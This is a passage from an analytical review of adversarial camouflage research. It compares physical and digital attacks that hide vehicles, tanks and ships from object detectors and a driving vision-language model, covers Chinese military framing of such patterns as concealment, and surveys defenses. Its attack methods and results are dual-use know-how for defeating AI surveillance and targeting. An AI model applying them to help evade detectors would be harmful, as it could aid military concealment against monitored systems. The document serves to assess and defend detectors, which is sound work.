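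Their explanations for the differences between detectors fit the digital results poorly. They attribute RT-DETR's resistance to its transformer design, which they expect to rely more on the whole object than on local texture. But in simulation the same texture raised RT-DETR's miss rate by 50 points, a larger increase than for either YOLO model. They also note that the newer YOLO versions resisted the wrap better, which one might expect because the texture was computed against YOLOv3. In simulation, though, YOLOv8 was slightly easier to fool than YOLOv5.

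### What the comparison leaves open

The researchers photographed the plain car about a week before the wrapped one, because the film had to be produced and applied in between. They acknowledge that they could not match the photographs one to one. They report only totals for the daytime set, although they deliberately varied direction, distance and height. In simulation, FCA's effect ranged from almost nothing to very large depending on the camera's height, so it may have varied as widely here without this showing in the totals.

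The most serious gap is that the car was not also tested in a wrap with an ordinary pattern. Liu and colleagues' turntable test of a 1:20 model included a random pattern, which lowered YOLOv3's detection rate from 63% to 44% and DETR's from 81% to 69%. It made no difference to Faster R-CNN, and SSD detected the randomly patterned car more often than the plain one. The drop for YOLOv3 was larger than the wrap's 13-point effect on YOLOv5. The full-size test therefore shows that this wrap made the Peugeot harder for YOLOv5 to detect, but not that computing the pattern against a detector contributed to the effect.

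The study also covers only one car with one texture, and a full-size test of a newer method such as RAUCA could give different results.

### A full-size trial that worked

Two years earlier, another Chinese team had hidden real cars far more successfully, though from a detector that used infrared images. In *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) put aluminum stickers on two Mercedes-Benz sedans. Most of the team worked at Tsinghua University, and three members also worked on PAV-Camou. An infrared camera records heat radiation. Aluminum gives off much less of it than a painted steel panel at the same temperature, so the stickers appear as dark shapes.

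The team first built a 3D model of the same type of Mercedes from infrared photographs of a real one. They then optimized the outlines and positions of five stickers to lower the objectness score of a Faster R-CNN detector retrained on infrared street scenes. For the physical test, they tested each car with the computed stickers, with randomly shaped stickers and with none, a comparison that the Peugeot study lacks. They took 3,688 images from 30 videos filmed in outdoor and underground parking lots.

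| Share of cars missed by Faster R-CNN | No stickers | Random stickers | Computed stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated images | 2.10% | 18.26% | 96.31% |
| 1:24 model, heated with water | 19.08% | 35.37% | 84.86% |
| Real cars, engine running | 0.66% | 6.21% | 91.49% |
| Real cars, engine off for an hour | 1.86% | 5.72% | 88.42% |

Random stickers barely affected detection of the real cars, so nearly all of the effect came from the computed shapes. The stickers with computed shapes also worked better on the real cars than on the scale model. A pattern can evidently still work at full size, even when it leaves most of the car uncovered.

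The test conditions favored Zhu and colleagues. They computed the stickers for the car they tested and attacked a detector they had full access to, whereas the Peugeot carried a texture made for another car and was tested only on unfamiliar detectors. They also used a confidence threshold of 0.6, which makes misses more likely than a threshold of 0.25. Their shapes have a single shade and sharp outlines, so printing or enlarging them does little damage. They tested six other detectors only in simulation, where those detectors missed the car in 73% to 96% of cases. The result applies to infrared cameras; an ordinary camera would show shiny stickers on the car.

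### Was the Peugeot the first?

Di and colleagues say that, to the best of their knowledge, their study is the first quantitative test of full-coverage adversarial camouflage on a real vehicle. They acknowledge earlier tests with stickers and strips, including the one on the Mercedes cars.

Researchers outside China had also tested partial coverings on real cars. *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020) used screens mounted on a car to switch between patches as the camera's position changed. Guesmi and colleagues report that YOLOv2 failed to detect the car in about 90% of video frames. The patches also worked on other car models, but not against detectors of a different design, and the test covered only a quarter circle of viewing angles. In one example from the Australian team's 2021 test, strips around a parked car lowered the objectness score from 0.914 to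 0.288. The team could not test every combination of car, patch and light because testing required aviation approval and enough staff.

None of these cars had a pattern over its whole body. The closest comparison is the full-size Audi in the 2026 study of multi-camera driving software. The claim therefore seems justified only for a car with its whole body covered, tested in visible light against ordinary detectors, with published miss rates.

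Most tests still use scale models. Also in March 2026, Fang and colleagues tested their camouflage by projecting it onto 3D-printed cars 18 centimeters long, and they had too few photographs to calculate a reliable average precision.

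## Why do Chinese defense authors treat this as concealment technology?

The wrap on the full-size Peugeot hardly changed how often most detectors found the car. Some Chinese defense authors nevertheless describe adversarial patterns as camouflage, because they expect software to examine more and more reconnaissance images. A pattern that makes the software err would protect the target, even if a person would spot the target at once. Yang and colleagues at the launch vehicle academy describe patch attacks in their introduction as a way to break a reconnaissance system's ability to recognize objects and so protect high-value targets.

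### From human analysts to models

The argument depends on two premises. The first is that armed forces increasingly use models to examine images. There is good evidence that China's own forces want to do this. *The PLA's AI Competitions* (Clay, 2020) describes a series of contests through which the Chinese military looks for new algorithms and young talent. The Rocket Force's contest that year had five subjects, all about recognizing, detecting or aligning images. Clay, a researcher at a US Air Force institute that studies China, concludes that the Rocket Force clearly intends to use AI to make its strikes more precise. The Rocket Force's engineering university also produced the texture on the Peugeot.

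Chinese vehicles have to hide from foreign detection models, not Chinese ones, but American researchers describe a similar trend. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues write in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the think tank RAND, that both the United States and its adversaries are investing heavily in AI to support military operations.

Detection models could also make ordinary camouflage less effective. In *Intelligent Camouflaged Target Detection Based on Information of Unmanned Aerospace Platforms*, Geng, Wu and colleagues (2025) modified a recent YOLO detector to find camouflaged targets and trained an image generator to produce extra examples for it. If such detectors work well, a camouflage net that fools only human observers is no longer enough, and a pattern designed to fool the detector becomes more attractive. These detectors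 are not yet reliable everywhere. *Airborne electro-optical target recognition algorithms* (2025), a review in a Chinese aerospace journal, still lists numerous difficulties in complex battlefield conditions.

The other premise, that fooling the model is enough, is much weaker. It holds best for a weapon that selects its target without a person, and fails if an analyst looks at the raw image. Yang and colleagues test only models and do not discuss human analysts.

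### What 伪装 and 欺骗 mean

The usual Chinese word for camouflage, 伪装 (*weizhuang*), also means disguise, as when someone pretends to be someone else. *Research developments in camouflage object detection* (Zhang, Wang and Fu, 2024) uses it in the visual sense, for targets that blend almost perfectly into their surroundings. Zhang, Wang and Fu work at the Army Engineering University, so military researchers evidently use the word for ordinary camouflage too.

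The second word, 欺骗 (*qipian*), means deception. Military writers pair camouflage with deception without reference to AI. Tseng Huan-yu, a major at Taiwan's army infantry training command, lists 偽裝欺敵, "camouflage and deceiving the enemy", as a keyword for an article on hiding mechanized infantry from satellites.

Yang and colleagues call an attack "deception" if the model assigns any wrong label, and "camouflage" only if it assigns the particular wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand, in their case "civilian car". Camouflage is therefore a kind of deception. AI researchers would call deception an untargeted attack and camouflage a targeted one. An English speaker might expect the two terms to be swapped, since passing off a tank as a car sounds more like deception.

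This definition of camouflage, which doesn't involve blending in, suits classifiers, the kind of model that Yang and colleagues attack. A classifier has no output for an empty scene, so an object can hide from it only by being labeled as something harmless.

Army researchers have explained why the choice of label matters. Duan and colleagues, who made classifiers label a jeep a tractor, considered attacks that accept any wrong label less interesting. Their classifiers distinguish so many types of car that they easily confuse one with another, so such a mistake is weak evidence that the pattern works. Similarly, a tank mislabeled as a howitzer counts as a successful deception, but anyone looking for tanks would probably attack a howitzer too.

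A third word, 对抗 (*duikang*), brings the subject even closer to military work. It means opposing or confronting someone, and it is the "adversarial" in 对抗样本 ("adversarial example"). *Intelligent Radar Image Recognition Countermeasures* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) translates it as "countermeasures" in the title and "adversarial" in the abstract. *Application progress of artificial intelligence in military confrontation* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2020) uses it for military confrontation. A Chinese defense engineer can thus read about adversarial attacks in a word that is already part of military vocabulary.

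### Tanks labeled as civilian cars

Yang and colleagues published their experiment in August 2025. Their images came from the 慧眼行动 (*Huiyan Xingdong*, roughly "Operation Discerning Eye") contest, which the military university NUDT ran with the Chinese Institute of Command and Control. There were 26,200 training images and 1,200 test images in 20 classes. The classes Yang and colleagues name include helicopters, early-warning aircraft, amphibious assault ships, main battle tanks and howitzers. At least one class, airliners, is civilian.

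Little else about the contest is public. Its full title describes it as a national challenge in the 对抗 of intelligent algorithms, which could mean that contestants attacked one another's models or simply that their algorithms competed. Clay's survey of military contests does not cover it but lists NUDT as a co-organizer of another contest in 2020, in which algorithms commanded simulated forces in an operation to seize islands.

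Yang and colleagues added pictures of civilian cars from a public collection and trained two classifiers, one based on the network VGG-16 and one on ResNet-50. They then computed patches that would make the classifiers label the military objects as civilian cars. The loss has two parts:

$$L=L_{\text{target}}+\alpha L_{\text{ori}}$$

The first term pulls the image toward the label "civilian car", and the second, weighted by *α* = 0.25, pushes it away from the correct label. When Yang and colleagues removed the first term, the classifiers still mislabeled most images, but never as "civilian car". Removing the second term made little difference.

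Yang and colleagues also changed how the program uses the gradient. A common method rescales the gradient at every step, which discards information about its strength, so they add some of the original gradient back. With the common method, accuracy fell almost as far, but again no image received the label "civilian car".

The way they apply the patch is unusual:

$$X_{\text{adv}}=M\odot P+X$$

*X* is the original image, *P* is the patch and *M* is a mask that limits the patch to a circle. The program adds the patch to the pixels underneath instead of covering them. It can raise or lower each pixel value by at most 60 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, so the tank remains visible through the patch.

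At the largest setting, the circle covers 60% of the image. In a square image, that means a circle 87% as wide as the picture. Much of it would usually fall on the ground or sky around the target, and nobody could paint the part that falls on the sky. Yang and colleagues ran the experiment only digitally, without printing anything.

The table gives results for patches computed on the VGG classifier with the strongest permitted changes. The tests used both classifiers, which together correctly recognized 95.7% of the original images.

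| Share of the image covered | Still recognized correctly | Labeled "civilian car" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42.7% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 35.3% | 1.7% |
| 30% | 27.7% | 6.2% |
| 40% | 16.5% | 19.7% |
| 50% | 9.2% | 35.9% |
| 60% | 6.0% | 42.5% |

Yang and colleagues found it easier to make the classifiers mislabel a target than to camouflage it as a chosen class. A patch covering a tenth of the image made the classifiers wrong more often than not, but almost never produced the chosen label. Even the largest patch produced it in fewer than half of the images, and in about another half the classifiers gave some other wrong label. Yang and colleagues do not say which labels these were, so it is unclear how many tanks were labeled howitzers and how many were labeled something an enemy would ignore.

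In their text, Yang and colleagues give the camouflage rate as 38.2%, but by their own definition it should be 42.5%, which is 100% minus the 57.5% of images that were not classified as cars. Subtracting 57.5% from the original accuracy of 95.7% instead gives 38.2%.

The headline drop to 6.0% is partly a white-box result, because Yang and colleagues computed the patch on one of the two classifiers they tested. The smallest and faintest patch, on 10% of the image with changes of at most 10, already lowered accuracy to 48.1%, about half of the original value. That would make sense if the score averages the two classifiers and the patch fooled VGG nearly every time but ResNet hardly ever. In that case, accuracy could fall to 6.0% only if the strongest patches also fooled ResNet, which would be a respectable transfer result. However, Yang and colleagues do not explain how they combine the two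 classifiers, and they tested no other models.

Patches computed on ResNet did worse, leaving accuracy at 27.3% and causing 28.9% of the images to be classified as cars. GDPA, an earlier method, left accuracy at 22.9% and caused 11.6% to be classified as cars, but it distorted the images about a third less by the paper's measure. When Yang and colleagues split their large circle into four smaller ones with the same total area, the share classified as cars fell from 42.5% to 24.3%. This drop matters for practical use because several small patches would be easier to fit onto a vehicle than one huge one.

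### Ships and a real detector

Yang and colleagues also tried the method on YOLOv5, which is closer to what a reconnaissance system would use, with images from HRSC2016, a public collection of overhead pictures of ships. This time each patch covered less than 2% of the ship's bounding box, which is at most about 10 by 10 pixels in a box of 100 by 50.

| Measure | No patch | With patch |
|---|---|---|
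| Precision | 52.2% | 26.9% |
| Recall | 33.7% | 16.2% |
| mAP@0.5 | 0.397 | 0.168 |
| mAP over overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95 | 0.297 | 0.115 |

The effect is large for such small patches, but the detector found only a third of the ships even before the attack. It labels them "boat", a COCO category, so it was probably trained on everyday photographs instead of satellite images. Yang and colleagues also set the confidence threshold at 0.7, far above the 0.25 used for the Peugeot, so even a small drop in a ship's score could turn a detection into a miss.

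This test was also digital, and it had no control patch. It shows that the method can disturb a weak ship detector, but not that it can hide a ship.

### The kill chain in a wargame

The case for concealment rests on what happens after the detector fails, and one Chinese author has tried to simulate that. Yuwei Chen works at the Chinese Aeronautical Establishment, a research institution that also supported the Chinese air force's drone-swarm contests, according to Clay. In 2022, Chen, in *The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field*, examined adversarial patterns as a way to interrupt the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to checking whether an attack has destroyed it. Chen uses the six steps of American targeting doctrine and adds up the time they take:

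$$T=T_{\text{find}}+T_{\text{fix}}+T_{\text{track}}+T_{\text{target}}+T_{\text{engage}}+T_{\text{assess}}$$

Armed forces want AI to shorten the steps that involve a lot of data. Chen argues that an adversarial pattern lengthens four of them: find, fix (establish exactly what and where the target is), target (decide whether and how to strike it) and assess. The pattern works without access to the enemy's computers, because the enemy's own sensors photograph it on the target and feed the image to the software.

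This is convincing for finding and identifying a target. But Chen also suggests that an attacker could disrupt any AI module in the targeting step, including those that set priorities or estimate harm to civilians. A pattern computed to fool an image detector would affect those modules only indirectly. They would receive a wrong label, or none, from the detector and might then produce wrong priorities or estimates.

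Chen tested the idea in the wargame *Command Modern Operations*. The blue side sends an RQ-180 reconnaissance drone to find targets at an airfield and F-35 fighters to bomb them, with an E-3 early-warning aircraft in support. The red side protects the airfield with air defenses and F-22 fighters. The airfield is plain in the first scenario and carries adversarial patterns in the second.

| | Plain airfield | Airfield with patterns |
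|---|---|---|
| Time to detect the target | 1 second | 358 seconds |
| Time to locate it | 1 second | 705 seconds |
| Ammunition lost | 6 | 16 |
| Aircraft lost | 0 | 4 |
| Length of the mission | About 6 minutes | About 31 minutes |
| Outcome | Target destroyed | Attack abandoned |

The drone recognized the disguised target only from about 3 nautical miles away, and the red side's air defenses then shot the drone down. Having lost the element of surprise, the blue commander gave up.

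The game doesn't measure what a pattern can do, because it contains no pattern, image or detector. Chen multiplied the target's recognizability by a random factor between 0.1 and 0.9, compared with 1 for the plain airfield. The result follows from that assumption. If recognizability drops far enough, the drone has to fly closer, and if it flies too close, the defenders shoot it down. Chen also reports only one result per scenario, although a different random factor could have changed the outcome.

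The Peugeot wrap is one check on how realistic the factor is. If the factor means the share of detections that survive, the wrap would correspond to 0.86 for YOLOv5, which is near the top of Chen's range, and 0.98 for RT-DETR, which is above it.

The scenario also favors the defender in other ways. An airfield doesn't move, and an attacker would normally have its coordinates already. In the game, the blue commander knows from intelligence that there is a target in the area, but nobody looks at the drone's pictures to find it. The effect of distance is also doubtful, because Chen's drone recognizes the target once it comes close, whereas the printed patches tested for *DOEPatch* worked best at close range and stopped working farther away.

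The wargame still illustrates why a partial effect could matter. A pattern that only forces a drone to come closer is useful if there are air defenses nearby. Chen's simulation cannot show whether any existing pattern does this.

### The same idea in Europe and the United States

Chinese authors were not the first to treat adversarial patterns as camouflage. Yang and colleagues cite two European papers as examples of military use, the Norwegian *Adversarial camouflage for naval vessels* (2019) and the Dutch study of aircraft patches by Adhikari and colleagues. Both have "camouflage" in the title and appeared at least five years before the Chinese paper.

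*Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, 2024) continued the Dutch work by studying how well an attack on a detector copes with changes in an object's type, orientation, position and size. The study used video from an image database for automatic target recognition and, like the work of Yang and colleagues, altered the images themselves. Den Hollander had also worked on the aircraft patches.

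In the United States, the Army Research Laboratory took part in *CAMOU* and later funded the work of Fang and colleagues. *CAMOU* used a driving simulator, but Chen describes it as putting stickers on real vehicles and cites it as evidence that armies are already experimenting. The mistake makes the American program look more advanced than the paper shows. Western readers of Chinese papers can also easily mistake simulated work for physical tests.

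Chen also mentions a 2018 study of the same weakness, supported by the Army Research Laboratory and the British Ministry of Defence, that examined how adversarial examples might affect allied forces that rely on AI. So Western defense institutions have also funded research on both sides of the problem.

### A test of one's own detector, or a way past another's

Most Chinese researchers in the field, including the Beihang group behind Dual Attention Suppression, present their patterns as tests of a model's robustness. In the abstract of their paper on aircraft patches, Lian and colleagues say that researchers devised such patches to test how vulnerable aerial detectors are, but that the existing ones are too weak. Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Transferable Adversarial Patch Generation Method for Object Detection*, also say that patches reveal weaknesses in neural networks, and they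 propose a way to make one patch work against several detectors.

Testing a defense is a good reason to develop stronger attacks. A detector that withstands a weak patch may still fail against a strong one, and laboratory tests can reveal this before the detector is used in the field. But a patch that works on many detectors also meets the needs of someone who wants to hide a vehicle or aircraft and doesn't know which detector the enemy uses.

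Some authors name both purposes. Peng and colleagues, also at Beihang, hope their review will help researchers design better physical attacks and build more trustworthy models. Gao and colleagues, at NUDT, treat designing adversarial radar images and defending against them as one problem. In their opening example, a small change to a radar image makes a network label a self-propelled howitzer a bulldozer, which would count as camouflage as Yang and colleagues use the term. But Gao and colleagues add that such images still have no reliable physical form and are far from practical use. Paint does not help because an attacker would have to change the radar echo, for instance with metal reflectors or a jammer.

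Duan and colleagues, who work at an army university, describe the second purpose in civilian terms. They conclude that their work can make recognition systems more secure and can also help develop "privacy protection" against such systems. The term is unusual for army research on a jeep, but it is technically accurate, because privacy and concealment both require keeping the system from recognizing its target.

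Authors writing about military AI don't always treat adversarial examples as a means of concealment. In their 2020 review of the field, Zhang, Shi and colleagues discuss them only under "intelligent defense", as something an enemy might use against one's own data, and describe ways to resist them, such as adding a layer of random noise to the network. In the section on attack, they cover planning and rapid data sharing but don't suggest using adversarial examples. In 2022, Chen gave attack and defense equal weight and predicted that armed forces would work on protecting their own AI while making the enemy's less reliable. However, a handful of papers by different authors isn't enough to show that opinion has shifted.

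Even the most openly military paper includes a defensive use. Yang and colleagues added 1,200 attacked images, with their correct labels, to the training data to make the classifiers harder to fool. They don't report how much this helped.

Testing a detector and hiding a vehicle call for different experiments. Someone testing their own detector has full access to it, so a white-box attack is a fair test of the worst case, and a digital attack is often enough. Someone hiding a tank needs a pattern that still works when painted on, in bad weather and at a distance, and that fools a detector they have never seen. Some papers state one purpose but run experiments closer to the other. Yang and colleagues write about protecting high-value targets, but their main experiment is a digital attack on their own classifiers and mostly shows how fragile those classifiers are. Di and colleagues write about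 security evaluation, but they test a real car outdoors against unfamiliar detectors, which is much closer to what a military would need to know before using such a pattern.

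## What can the owner of a detector do against it?

Many researchers who publish adversarial patterns say they want to make detectors harder to fool, but work on defenses started late. *Review of adversarial examples for object detection* (2022), in a Chinese imaging journal, still describes defenses for detectors as few and not effective enough. Many more exist now, though researchers have tested most of them on people with patches, not on painted vehicles.

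### Training on patterned examples

The most direct defense is to show the detector patterned objects with the correct labels during training. In adversarial training, the software computes new patterns against the detector as it learns:

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\delta}\,L\big(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here *θ* stands for the parameters of the detector *f*, *x* is a training image, *δ* is the pattern added to it, *y* is the correct answer and *L* is the detector's error. The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding the pattern that causes the largest error. The outer part adjusts the detector to reduce that error.

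In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), from Tsinghua University and Huawei, trained detectors on images with strong patches on part of each object and faint noise over the whole image. They then used their full access to the trained detectors to attack them with a patch and two kinds of clothing covered in an adversarial texture. Xiaolin Hu, a member of the team, had helped develop both clothing textures. The table gives Faster R-CNN's average precision for people in digital tests.

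| Defense | Patch | Clothing (AdvTexture) | Clothing (AdvCaT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Training on patches only | 35% | 2% | 1% |
| Training on patches and faint noise | 73% | 25% | 20% |
| The same, with patches only where the detector is most sensitive (PBCAT) | 78% | 60% | 56% |
| Masking with Jedi | 64% | 2% | 1% |
| Masking with NAPGuard | 47% | 2% | 0.4% |

Training a detector on patches alone gave almost no protection against patterned clothing. This matters for vehicles because adversarial camouflage also covers most of their surface. Larger training patches did not help either, perhaps because they hide so much of the object that the detector has little left to learn from.

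PBCAT lowered Faster R-CNN's accuracy on ordinary photographs of people by less than one percentage point. But it worked unevenly on other detectors. The transformer detector DN-DETR reached 57% on one kind of clothing but only 17% on the other.

The best evidence on real cars comes from the United States and Abu Dhabi. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) returned to the side street from the Australian roof-patch experiment and retrained YOLOv3 on only 780 images of it. They put patches of random pixels on the cars and, in part of the training, blacked out everything outside the cars' bounding boxes. This taught the detector to recognize a car with something on its roof and to rely less on the surroundings.

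The next test used a printed roof patch computed on the original detector. The patched cars' average objectness score was 0.01 with the original detector, 0.38 after ordinary retraining on images of the street, and 0.75 with ARMOR. Only ARMOR's average exceeds the usual detection threshold of 0.5.

### Finding and masking the pattern

A second approach is to clean the image before it reaches the detector, without changing the detector itself. A separate program looks for areas that resemble an adversarial patch and covers, blurs or repaints them.

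*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compares nine defenses, mostly of this kind, on 11 detectors. Average precision for detecting people with patches was 31% without a defense and about 76% with each of the best three, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard. NAPGuard comes from the Beihang group that developed Dual Attention Suppression. PAD needs about 30 seconds per image, which is far too slow for live video, while NutNet needs less than a tenth of a second.

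These results depend on the attacker not knowing about the defense. In this comparison, NAPGuard raised Faster R-CNN's average precision from 46% to 86%. In the test by Li and colleagues, where the attack took the defense into account, NAPGuard raised the detector's average precision only from 37% to 47%, and it did nothing against the clothing.

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* that a pattern spread over a whole surface is harder to locate than a patch. They write that researchers had tested earlier defenses of this kind only on patches, but Li and colleagues had already tried several on clothing. Another problem is that masking a texture that covers a whole car also hides the car.

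The method of Zhang and colleagues, also from Tsinghua, measures contrast between neighboring areas at several scales and blurs the places where it is unusually strong. At the finest scale, the measure is the difference in brightness between two neighbors, multiplied by about 0.71. Neighbors at 0.2 and 0.8 give 0.42, and neighbors at 0.50 and 0.55 give 0.04. The blurred image then goes to an adversarially trained detector. In tests against attacks designed to beat the method, they report an average precision about 22% higher than with earlier defenses, presumably in percentage points.

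The weakness is that harmless things have strong contrasts too. Zhang and colleagues mention bold T-shirts, and overhead images are full of road markings and rubble. When Wang and colleagues tried PAD on the side street, it masked only one of two patches in one example. They suspect that nearby clutter, such as a construction site, made the smooth patches look normal. With the same retrained detector, PAD raised the average score of patched cars from 0.36 to 0.48.

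### Running a second detector

A pattern designed to fool one detector often works poorly against others, so an owner could run two or three different detectors and accept a detection from any of them. Researchers use groups of detectors much more often to compute patterns than to defend against them, and direct tests of this defense are hard to find.

In a digital test in *ARMOR*, a roof patch computed on YOLOv3 lowered the average score of a retrained YOLOv3 from 0.96 to 0.36. The same patch lowered the score of YOLO11n, a much smaller and newer model retrained on the same street, only from 0.66 to 0.55. YOLO11n was worse at recognizing plain cars but better at recognizing patched ones, so it would have been a useful backup.

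Using several detectors and accepting an alarm from any of them increases false alarms. If three detectors each raise a false alarm in 2% of empty images, and their errors are independent, at least one will raise a false alarm in 5.9% of those images. Requiring two detectors to agree reduces the false alarms, but then a pattern that fools two of the three hides the vehicle. The detectors may also share a weakness, especially if they come from the same family or were trained on the same photographs.

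### Using video and other viewpoints

Video gives a detector many chances to find a vehicle. If a pattern hid the vehicle in 90% of frames and the frames were independent, the vehicle would stay hidden through 20 of them only 12% of the time. Neighboring frames are nearly identical, so the real figure would be higher, but a drone that circles the vehicle does get different views.

Software can also look for patches by checking for inconsistency between frames. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) describes a method for self-driving cars that does this, then locates the pixels responsible and masks them in blocks of 20 by 20. A texture that looks much the same in every frame may not cause such an inconsistency.

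*Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defends a detector by moving the camera. The Tsinghua system combines earlier views with the current image and chooses the next viewpoint to reduce its uncertainty. It was tested in the CARLA simulator on 41 vehicles, each with a patch on its side that filled a quarter of the vehicle's bounding box in the first view.

Average precision in the table is the mean over overlap requirements from 0.5 to 0.95. The range covers four kinds of attack.

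| Defense | No patch | With patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 28% to 39% |
| Masking with PatchZero, trained on adversarial patches | 81% | 41% to 76% |
| Moving camera | 83% | 82% to 83% |

PatchZero did worst against a patch that imitates ordinary camouflage, while the moving camera handled all four patches about equally well. But the patch was on one side of the vehicle, so the camera could move to a view that showed less of it. If the pattern covered the whole car, every side would show it. The defense also needs time and a camera that can move, which rules out fixed roadside cameras and most satellite images.

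Only the tests by Li and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues used patterns that cover a whole surface, and that surface was clothing. The roof patches in *ARMOR* and the side patches in CARLA covered only part of each vehicle. None of the studies tests a defense against a whole-body vehicle texture such as FCA or RAUCA, so the defenses' reported success rates may not apply to such textures.

### Adding a second kind of sensor

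A color pattern computed to fool a detector that uses ordinary camera images may not change a vehicle's heat or radar echo, so infrared or radar images may still reveal a vehicle that the detector misses.

*Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) uses multispectral, polarization and infrared images to find camouflaged vehicles. It combines the results from the different sensors after detection. Many similar systems merge the images before detection, which requires aligning them pixel by pixel and can slow the system down.

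A detector with a second sensor can still be deceived. Military camouflage often suppresses heat as well as color. The aluminum stickers hid the two Mercedes cars from an infrared detector, though an ordinary camera would show the stickers. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) describes clothing meant to fool detectors that use both visible and thermal images. Radar is probably harder to fool, since adversarial radar images still could not be reliably reproduced with physical objects in 2023.

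Peng and colleagues at Beihang consider physical attacks on layered systems with several sensors and platforms a promising research subject, because knowing these systems' weaknesses could lead to more robust designs.

### A fixed pattern against a model that can change

Someone who wraps a vehicle has to choose the pattern in advance, usually without knowing which detector will be used against it. The owner of the detector can replace the model at any time, and newer detectors resisted the wrap on the Peugeot better than YOLOv5 did. An owner who has photographs of the patterned vehicle can also train the detector on them, much as *RAUCA* recommends.

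The ARMOR results suggest that an owner can prepare a detector before seeing an attacker's pattern. After training with random patches on fewer than 800 images, the detector was much harder to fool with a computed patch that was absent from its training.

This advantage is limited because a missed vehicle leaves no box on the screen, so the owner may not learn that anything went wrong. Someone has to find the vehicle by other means, such as a second sensor or an analyst checking the raw images, before anyone can add it to the training data.

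The concealer may also need to avoid detection only briefly. If a pattern delays detection until an aircraft has taken off or a launcher has moved, as the kill-chain argument assumes, retraining the detector a week later is too late.

A concealer who learns about the new detector can compute a new pattern for it, and a film wrap is easier to remove than paint. In digital tests, Wang and colleagues computed roof patches directly against the detector they had trained with ARMOR. The patched cars' average score was 0.62 with the standard attack and 0.48, just below the usual threshold, with the strongest variation. With the other defenses they tested, the average score under the standard attack was 0.14 to 0.30. Retraining therefore made the attack harder but not impossible.

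A retrained detector may also raise more false alarms. When Wang and colleagues stopped training after the stage with blacked-out backgrounds, average precision on plain cars was only 64%, because the detector drew boxes around parts of the background. A further stage that included ordinary images brought it back to 100%, though the test set was only 63 images from the same street.

Even a small increase in the false-alarm rate can matter when targets are rare. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 images show a vehicle. If the detector raises a false alarm in 1% of the empty images, analysts have to check about 100 false alarms to find those 10. At 3%, they have to check about 300, and may start to ignore alarms or raise the detector's threshold.

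Retraining can also make a detector worse at finding plain vehicles. Wang and colleagues filmed moving, palm-sized toy cars, which came out blurred. The average score for cars without a patch fell from 0.92 with the original detector to 0.65 with ARMOR, probably because the training images had no motion blur. For cars with a patch, it rose from 0.11 to 0.59. To choose between the two detectors, an owner would have to estimate what share of vehicles will carry a patch.

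### Are vision-language models harder to fool?

The owner of a detector could check its results with a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in words. Because this model works differently from a detector, a texture computed to defeat a detector might not affect it.

*Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Kong, Yu and colleagues, September 2025) tested this in CARLA on the model Dolphins, a driving assistant published in 2024. The team is mainly from Sun Yat-sen University and includes Aishan Liu from the Beihang group. They put different textures on a simulated car and measured how often these led the model to give wrong answers about what it saw (perception), what would happen next (prediction) and what to do (planning).

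| Texture | Perception | Prediction | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DAS | 5% | 16% | 36% |
| FCA | 4% | 24% | 26% |
| RAUCA | 18% | 40% | 14% |
| UCA, computed for vision-language models | 28% | 56% | 78% |

The three textures made for other vision models rarely disturbed perception, the task closest to detection, but they did more damage to predictions and plans. Kong and colleagues also had language models such as GPT-4 score the answers, with the answers about a plain car set at 10. The score was 8.4 with FCA and 8.2 with the random texture, so by this measure FCA did no more harm than a random texture. UCA lowered the score to 4.3, but Kong and colleagues acknowledge that their attack works mainly when they have full access to the model.

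*Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* (2025) reports more favorable results for vision-language models fine-tuned for three driving tasks, including vehicle detection. Under attacks the models had not seen in training, their performance fell by less than 8% on average, compared with 33% to 74% for ordinary networks. The average covers all three tasks, so it is weak evidence about painted vehicles in particular.

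Both studies are from 2025 and concern models adapted for driving. No one seems to have published a test of vehicle textures on the general-purpose models of 2026, or of any vision-language model on aerial photographs of a real patterned vehicle.
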